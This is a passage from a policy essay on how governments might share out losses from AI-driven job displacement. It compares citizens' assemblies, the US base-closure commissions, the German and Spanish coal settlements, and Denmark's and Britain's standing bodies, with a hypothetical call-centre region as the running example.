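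An assembly's answer is harder for politicians to avoid when the question is narrow. After the Irish vote on abortion, everyone could see whether politicians agreed with it. By contrast, a government that receives 149 proposals can adopt the easy ones and announce a high adoption rate. But whoever writes a narrow question also decides what is left out. If officials had written the Swiss agenda, the levy on AI providers might never have come up.

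A public vote answers Lafont's objection that citizens outside the room never agreed to anything, but it also means that the proposal can lose. British Columbia's assembly recommended a new voting system in 2004. In the referendum that followed, 57.7 per cent of voters supported it, short of the 60 per cent the government required. A rejected proposal is still a good democratic outcome. The Irish government at least learned where voters stood from the 2024 referendums, whereas French voters had no referendum on their assembly's proposals.

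This evidence comes from only four cases, interpreted in hindsight. Governments may also commit themselves mainly when they already intend to act, in which case the promise reflects political will and does not cause the outcome. Irish politicians in 2016, for example, could already see public opinion on abortion in the polls. The same Irish assembly, under the same rules, was followed by a referendum on abortion but not by a tax on farm emissions, which is better evidence of how much the process matters. Whether a well-organised group would lose money seems at least as important as the assembly's design.

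This is bad news for the call-centre region, because any plan to pay the workers costs the 20 owners money. The council could improve the odds by asking a specific question, such as what share of the displaced workers' lost pay the owners should cover, and by agreeing in advance to put the answer on the ballot.

### Which AI questions to give an assembly

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to judging afterwards whether institutions behaved legitimately. They are badly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. They are also too slow to choose an emergency response, though they could set limits in advance on what officials may do.

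The same division works for jobs. In the June debate an Irish member raised the case of Covalen, a contractor for Meta that had made 720 workers redundant and blamed 540 of the losses on AI. Martin replied that some companies might be cutting staff to pay for their investment in AI, not because AI was doing the work. Forty citizens with four free days can't find out which explanation is right, but they can judge whether the reason should affect what the workers receive, a question on which economists have no special authority.

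The obvious objection to using citizens' assemblies for AI is that they are slow. About 22 months passed in Ireland between the resolution that created the assembly and the abortion referendum, and about the same in France between the first meeting and the climate law. The question of abortion changed little in that time, but a recommendation about a particular AI model or product could be out of date before anyone voted on it.

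An assembly can get around some of this by making conditional decisions. For example, the region's residents could recommend that wage insurance start automatically whenever more than 500 office jobs disappear within twelve months, whatever the reason. They wouldn't have to predict what AI will do, and officials would only have to count the lost jobs. This is close to Xiyue's idea of setting the limits of emergency action beforehand, and the decision would still make sense however fast the models improved. It would also be easier to reach early, while few people know whether they will lose their jobs.

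Some advocates want to go further and ask an assembly how fast AI should develop. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026), writing with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, compares the race between laboratories and between the United States and China to a "stag hunt" in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, but each is tempted to leave for a hare that he can catch alone. All of them prefer the stag, but a hunter settles for the hare when he stops trusting the others. Similarly, every laboratory might prefer a shared slowdown but keep racing because it expects its rivals to race. Landemore and Tang argue that the competitors need assurance more than force. Independent evaluators inside the companies could check who is slowing down, and a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, could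 be a witness that all sides believe.

How much risk to accept for faster progress is a question of values, so it passes Xiyue's test. It is less certain that the race is a stag hunt. If either government would rather be ahead than have both countries be safe, assurance won't help. Such an assembly would also need to be independent to be believed, which means no parliament would have agreed to reply to it.

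Others propose to attach deliberation to existing institutions. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, has set out five options, listed by The Living Library, which include having citizens review AI summits and scientific reports, holding linked dialogues around the world, and adding AI to deliberations already planned. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for which the group acts as interim secretariat, wants community assemblies built into international AI governance. Such arrangements would at least ensure that a named official receives the recommendations. None of them would decide who pays a call-centre worker's lost wages, because national and local governments keep the power to tax the owners.

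## Commissions and negotiated settlements that share out losses

When Irish politicians asked for a citizens' assembly on AI, the Taoiseach proposed a forum of government, unions and employers instead. Governments often use such bodies to share out losses, partly because the members can make and keep promises on behalf of the groups they represent. A union can call off a strike and an employers' federation can commit its firms, while citizens chosen by lot can only make recommendations. Some governments instead appoint experts, who can be open about the losses each option involves because they don't face re-election.

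### Closing military bases as a single package

Closing an unneeded military base saves each American taxpayer a little money but can badly hurt the nearby town, so members of Congress fight to keep their local bases open. A 1977 law required the Department of Defense to complete long assessments before closing a large base, and opponents could challenge these in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019), the law effectively stopped big closures in the United States. In 1988 Congress created another process for closing bases, which it used for five rounds, the last in 2005.

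The defense secretary proposes a list of bases to close or shrink. An independent commission holds open hearings, visits bases and may change the list. In 2005 it had nine members, and the party leaders in Congress could recommend six of them. If the president accepts the commission's list, the closures go ahead unless Congress rejects the whole list within 45 days. Congress can't amend it.

Suppose 100 members each represent a district, and the list proposes closing ten bases, each in a different district. Each closure costs its own district 50 and saves every district 1, so the total savings exceed the cost. If members can amend the list, the member for a threatened base will ask colleagues to drop it. Each colleague loses only 1 by agreeing, and may need the same favour next year. If all ten members strike that bargain, no base closes. If members must accept or reject the whole list, accepting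 it leaves ten districts 40 worse off and the other ninety 10 better off.

The president has already accepted the list and would presumably veto a rejection, so opponents need a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Another Congressional Research Service report describes the committee deadlines that ensure opponents still get a vote. Members can therefore vote against closing their own base, and tell their constituents so, without saving it. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the list.

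Each round cut the military's infrastructure by about 5 per cent on average, measured by replacement cost. Towns received some help, since they could form a redevelopment authority and obtain the land cheaply or free if they used it to create jobs. But the process worked mainly because closure was the default.

The cost of the 2005 round also discouraged Congress from holding another, because members will give up the power to amend a list of closures only if they trust the figures behind it. The round's one-time cost rose from an estimated $21 billion to $35.1 billion, mostly because the Defense Department used the closures to pay for new construction. The Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025) puts spending on all five rounds at $64.5 billion, about 50% more than the commissions had estimated. The department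 asked for another round in every budget request from 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused each time.

### What Germany paid to end coal

In June 2018 the German government asked a commission to set an end date for coal-fired power, help meet the country's climate targets and find new jobs for the mining regions. Its 28 voting members came from energy companies, industry, unions, environmental groups, science and the regions. Three members of parliament and eight federal ministries took part without a vote. The World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, counts the ministries' non-voting participation as a strength in *Germany’s “Coal Commission”*.

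*Making Just Transition A Reality* (Tasini, 2025) reports that leaks nearly broke up the commission. Details of its full meetings reached the public quickly, sometimes while members were still talking, and the unions discussed leaving. The chairs then formed a smaller group, which negotiated most of the financial terms. One chair, Ronald Pofalla, had been Angela Merkel's chief of staff and could confirm what the government would pay. Members scheduled five hours for the final session in January 2019, but it took about twenty.

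They agreed by 27 votes to 1 to end coal power by 2038 at the latest. The dissenter represented villages in Lusatia, in eastern Germany, that stood in the way of mine extensions. Litz, Graichen and Peter (2019), in *The German Coal Commission*, estimated what the package would cost the federal budget up to 2038. (Litz had advised one of the chairs.)

| Purpose | Billion euros |
|---|---|
| Investment in mining regions | 40 |
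| Holding down electricity prices | 16–32 |
| Compensation for power plant operators | 5–10 |
| Support for coal workers | 5–7 |
| Cancelling emission permits | 3–4 |
| Total | 69–93 |

About 32,800 people worked directly in coal, so the workers' share comes to between €150,000 and €210,000 each. At the energy company RWE, a union agreement covering around 10,000 employees rules out dismissals over the closures. Workers aged 58 or over can stop work and receive at least 80 per cent of their last net pay for up to five years, until they retire. Younger workers get another job inside the company or help finding one outside it, with paid training.

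Parliament turned most of the commission's recommendations into law in July 2020, although they weren't binding, as the climate think tank E3G (2019) had pointed out. In January 2020, eight former members, including the chair Barbara Praetorius, had accused the government of abandoning the compromise, partly because it planned to let a new coal plant open against the commission's advice.

*Overcoming political stalemates* (2023), based on interviews with 18 commission members, concludes that established interests dominated and that the end date was too late for the 1.5-degree climate goal. It also argues that the commission moved the German debate from whether to leave coal to how to do it. That seems fair, since a later government agreed with RWE to bring the exit in the Rhineland forward to 2030.

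The regional money is harder to judge. Tasini reports that some of it pays for long-planned school and building repairs unrelated to coal, and that the German union federation can't tell whether the projects create jobs. The law promised unions a say over the federal share, but one official told him they had never been invited and called it a "closed shop".

### Spain's miners and the governing party

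Spain's coal industry was much smaller and depended on subsidies. European Union rules allowed subsidies to uncompetitive mines only if the mines closed by the end of 2018. The Socialist government that took office in June 2018 spent six weeks negotiating with mining companies, provincial governments and unions. industriAll Europe's *Just Transition Agreement* (2025) names the unions as CCOO, UGT and USO, and the companies' association as Carbunión.

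The October 2018 agreement closed 28 mines by the end of 2019 and promised €250 million for the mining areas by 2027. An estimated 1,677 miners and subcontractors would lose their jobs. Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger miners received €10,000, 35 days' pay for each year worked, and retraining.

A general election followed in April 2019. Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, compared 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces. The Socialist vote rose in both groups, but by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining areas, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 3.1 points. The gap between the two groups had been steady in earlier elections, which supports the view that the agreement caused the larger rise.

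Governments usually lose votes when jobs disappear, but the effect is small. Bolet and colleagues cite a study in which the governing party lost 1.6 points in Spanish municipalities where firms had moved work abroad.

The Socialist vote did not rise more in places with more miners, so the payments to individuals probably weren't the main reason. It rose more in Asturias, where about 31 per cent of mining workers belonged to unions, than in the other two provinces, where about 20 per cent did. Union officials held local meetings to explain the deal and endorsed the Socialists before the election. This is consistent with people taking their cue from organisations they trusted, but Asturias may differ from the other provinces in ways unrelated to unions.

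Both sides of the industry wanted a later closing date than the minister did, but they respected her for being open about hers. One official said the aim was "to win the trust of the actors by honesty". A minister responsible for AI could try the same by telling call-centre workers that the jobs will go before discussing the terms.

Coal was an easy case, though, because the companies had little to bargain with in an industry that was disappearing anyway. Coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3 per cent in 2018 to 2.8 per cent in 2022, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*. AI companies have more bargaining power because they are growing and many can serve a country from outside it.

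### Who pays for the package

Spain's €250 million works out to about €149,000 per job lost, although the money was for the whole area. The lower German figure for coal workers is about €152,000. Each worker in the call-centre region loses 15,000 a year, or 150,000 over ten years, which either amount would roughly cover.

Few governments could do this on a large scale. In the United States, 6.1 million people are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to change jobs. If a tenth of them lost their work, paying each the lower German amount would cost about €93 billion, as much as the top estimate for Germany's entire coal exit.

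Taxpayers financed both coal settlements, and in Germany some of the money went to the plant owners. The region would like its 20 owners to pay. American dockworkers won a deal of that kind in 1960, when the Pacific coast longshore union gave up work rules that had kept machines out of the ports. In return, employers paid about $29 million into a fund over five and a half years. The fund guaranteed fully registered dockers against layoffs and gave long-serving men a lump sum at retirement, and nobody had to prove that a machine had taken their job.

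The dockers may have had more bargaining power than call-centre workers do, because they could close every port on the coast, while a call centre's owners may be able to run its software from anywhere. Even with that power, the dockers probably settled for too little, because shipping containers soon saved their employers far more than the settlement had cost.

### Denmark's council and Britain's committee

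In 2017, before the losses arrived, Denmark's prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, set up the Disruption Council to discuss how new technology would affect work. He chaired the council, which brought ministers together with union leaders, employers, company executives and researchers. It could analyse issues and make proposals but had no power to make decisions.

The council's discussions ran alongside formal bargaining. In October 2017 the government, unions and employers agreed to reform adult education, including a fund of 395 million kroner to help workers train for a different trade. The council published its last report in early 2019, a few months before an election led to a change of government.

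The members seem to have worked together fairly easily, but they never had to settle who would bear a loss. Danish employers can already dismiss people with little difficulty, the state pays for retraining, and insured workers can draw unemployment benefit for up to two years. The hard part for a country without those arrangements would be negotiating them.

Britain's Climate Change Committee is a standing body of experts with a chair and five to eight members. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, parliament sets limits on emissions for five-year periods, about twelve years ahead. The committee recommends each limit, and a government that chooses a different one must publish its reasons. The committee also reports on progress every year, and ministers must present a response to parliament.

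Up to 2021, governments of both main parties set limits close to the recommended ones. Their plans for meeting those limits were weaker, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the plans fell short of the Act. The committee estimates what its advice would cost households, but it has no money to give them, so the Treasury still decides who pays. An equivalent for AI could count the displaced workers each year, report how much of their old pay they had recovered and require ministers to respond.

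### Closed doors and deadlines

In their 2013 chapter "Deliberative Negotiation", the political theorists Mark Warren and Jane Mansbridge argue that people who bargain in private can admit what they really need, test ideas without committing to them and look for trades that leave both sides better off. In public, negotiators' own supporters see every concession as weakness.

Suppose the call-centre workers can force a two-year delay through strikes and planning objections. The owners receive 40 million of the yearly gain, so the delay costs them 80 million and saves the workers 60 million. Any payment from the owners to the workers between those two figures leaves both sides better off than the delay would. At 70 million, each worker gets 35,000 at once, and customers get their lower bills two years sooner.

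Neither side can easily say in public what it would settle for. If the union leader admits she would drop the delay for 60 million, members who want to stop the software altogether will call her a traitor. If the owners admit they would pay 80 million, nobody will settle for less. A mediator who hears both figures in confidence can tell them a deal is possible.

The German commission fits the theory well, since members made each other offers only after leaving the full meetings, which leaked. But Radtke and Löw Beer (2024), in *Legitimizing sustainability transitions through stakeholder participation*, interviewed 14 of its members and rated its democratic legitimacy as only moderate, partly because the process was not transparent or accountable enough. Warren and Mansbridge accept secrecy only if, among other conditions, the negotiators represent the people affected and publicly explain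 the result afterwards. A council could keep the offers confidential but publish the agreement, the reasons for it and who gave up what before anyone voted on it.

Privacy doesn't help if one side is happy to wait. The volume containing the chapter also recommends "penalty defaults", which are rules that leave everyone worse off if the parties fail to agree.

| Case | What politicians must do next | If nobody acts |
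|---|---|---|
| US base closures | Reject the whole list within 45 days, or let it stand | The bases close |
| German coal commission | Nothing | The report remains advice |
| Spanish coal agreement | Carry out a deal the government has signed | Uncompetitive mines lose their right to subsidies |
| Danish Disruption Council | Nothing | Existing rules continue |
| British Climate Change Committee | Reply in public and explain any different limit | Campaigners can go to court |

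If talks fail in the call-centre region, the owners still bring in the software and the workers get nothing. The council could change that by ruling that a levy of 30 million a year starts in twelve months unless the two sides agree on something else. The owners would then have a reason to negotiate, as long as they believed the levy would survive the next election.

### People without an organisation

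Negotiated settlements tend to favour people who are represented in the negotiations. German environmental groups at first put the number of workers affected at about 25,000. The unions insisted on counting suppliers as well, and the final report gave about 60,000 jobs related to lignite (brown coal). Organised interests can therefore speak for people beyond their own members, but the best terms still went to people employed directly by the coal companies. An estimated 50,000 people work for suppliers, and Tasini notes that union agreements cover only about half of them.

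A firm that promises to lay nobody off can still shrink by not replacing those who leave. Protection against dismissal can therefore shift losses onto people who haven't been hired yet, and no union bargains for them. Some casual workers on the West Coast docks were in a similar position, since they did the same work as fully registered dockers but without the guarantee that came with full registration.

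Freelance translators and illustrators have the same difficulty, and competition law in many countries limits self-employed people's ability to bargain together over prices. Migrants may belong to a union but often can't vote, so politicians have less reason to listen to them. The owners and the displaced workers could agree to reserve the remaining jobs for local people, leaving out the 1,000 newcomers in the region.

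Defenders of negotiation can reply that not everyone can take part, and that a settlement among organised groups is better than none. The German villages did have a seat, but the other members outvoted them. One partial remedy is to appoint someone to argue for future workers, with the right to see the figures and publish a dissent. Another is to let a citizens' assembly set the principles, such as how much lost pay people should recover, before the organised groups bargain over the details.

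A commission can also spend some of the money on the whole region. In Spain and Germany, miners got personal payments, while their regions got roads, research institutes and support for new businesses, which a school-leaver might use. Bolet and colleagues cite surveys in which people in coal regions preferred spending on the whole community to payments for the workers alone. Regional spending suits mine closures better than AI job losses, because people who lose office work are scattered across many places.

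### Experts, elites and broken consensus

Voters who distrust elites may see a commission as proof that they are right. The German paper *Wie legitim ist der Kohlekompromiss?* observes that expert commissions are always open to dispute, because they move negotiations out of the elected bodies where they belong. A displaced worker may not care that the professor setting her wage insurance has no party, because she can't vote him out and his own job is not at risk.

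Elected politicians made the final decisions in these cases. Congress wrote the rules for closing bases and could reject each list, and the British and German parliaments voted on the limits and the laws. But politicians may use the experts as cover. A minister who says the committee requires a policy is avoiding an argument that voters are entitled to hear. It is more honest for the experts to set out several options, naming who would lose under each, and for ministers to defend their choice.

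Britain's climate law has lost the cross-party support that once made it look like the best example of taking a long-term question out of party politics. Only a handful of MPs opposed it in 2008, and in 2019 a Conservative government raised the target to net zero emissions by 2050. But in 2023 Rishi Sunak, a later Conservative prime minister, delayed a ban on new petrol cars, and in October 2025 the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the law. Reform UK, a radical-right party that was then leading the polls, also opposed the net zero target.

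The duty to respond worked for about fifteen years, but it could bind only governments that accepted the Act. The parties had agreed on a target but not on who would pay for it, and the consensus may have lasted as long as it did because the largest costs to households, such as replacing boilers and cars, were still to come.

Germany's settlement has held up better so far. Tasini reports that the conservatives who won the 2025 election said the coal compromise should continue and the regions should get their money. One plausible reason is that the payments created supporters in several states, each with its own government. But American trade assistance had supporters too, and Congress let it expire, so payments don't guarantee that a settlement will last.

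A broken consensus isn't always a loss. British voters can now choose between parties that disagree about climate targets, which Schattschneider would have welcomed. But the change harms people who planned around the old agreement, such as a worker who retrained to install heat pumps. People would also plan around a compensation scheme for AI, which is another reason to pay them in advance.

### Official bodies on AI and work

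Governments set up or announced several bodies on AI in 2025 and 2026. Most deal with adoption, skills or research, and none of the bodies in the table can award compensation.

| Country | Body | Main task | Role in compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Economic Strategy Review committee on restructuring (August 2025) | How to help firms and workers through closures and job changes | Can recommend support |
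| Singapore | National AI Council (announced February 2026) | Directing AI adoption in major industries | No stated role |
| South Korea | National AI Strategy Committee (September 2025) | National AI strategy | No stated role |
| Britain | AI and the Future of Work Unit (January 2026) | Monitoring effects on jobs and advising ministers | Can advise |
| United States | AI Workforce Research Hub (proposed July 2025) | Measuring effects on the labour market | No stated role |

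Older European bodies have similar limits. According to Goodger and colleagues, Germany's AI Observatory, in the labour ministry, commissions research and develops indicators, and France's LaborIA studies how AI changes jobs and the need for retraining. They also feared that the 2025 roadmap for the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act, which concentrated on enforcing existing protections, would do too little.

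These mandates resemble what politicians say in parliament. Chueri and Törnberg cite Singapore as a country that has put AI adoption at the centre of its economic and workforce strategy. But since April 2025, lower- and middle-income workers there who lose their jobs involuntarily can also receive up to 6,000 Singapore dollars over six months while they look for work, whether or not AI was responsible. The government developed the scheme with unions and employers, which suggests that general labour institutions may handle compensation before any AI council does.

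South Korea's Economic, Social and Labor Council brings together government, unions and employers. One of the country's two big union federations has stayed away since 1999, after bitter disputes over a law that made layoffs easier. Such a forum can hardly share out losses from AI if many organised workers expect it to be used against them.

German law already provides for compensation when a company with more than 20 employees plans large layoffs. The works council, which the staff elect, can demand a "social plan" to soften the losses, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair can impose one. The employer pays, whether software, imports or bad management caused the layoffs. Because the board can impose a plan if bargaining fails, workers don't have to trust a future government to compensate them.

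The sums are modest, however. A common starting point for severance in Germany is half a month's pay for each year of service. A call-centre worker earning €40,000 a year would get about €16,700 after ten years, or roughly thirteen months of the pay she stands to lose. Many firms have no works council, and a firm that only stops hiring may never have to negotiate a social plan.
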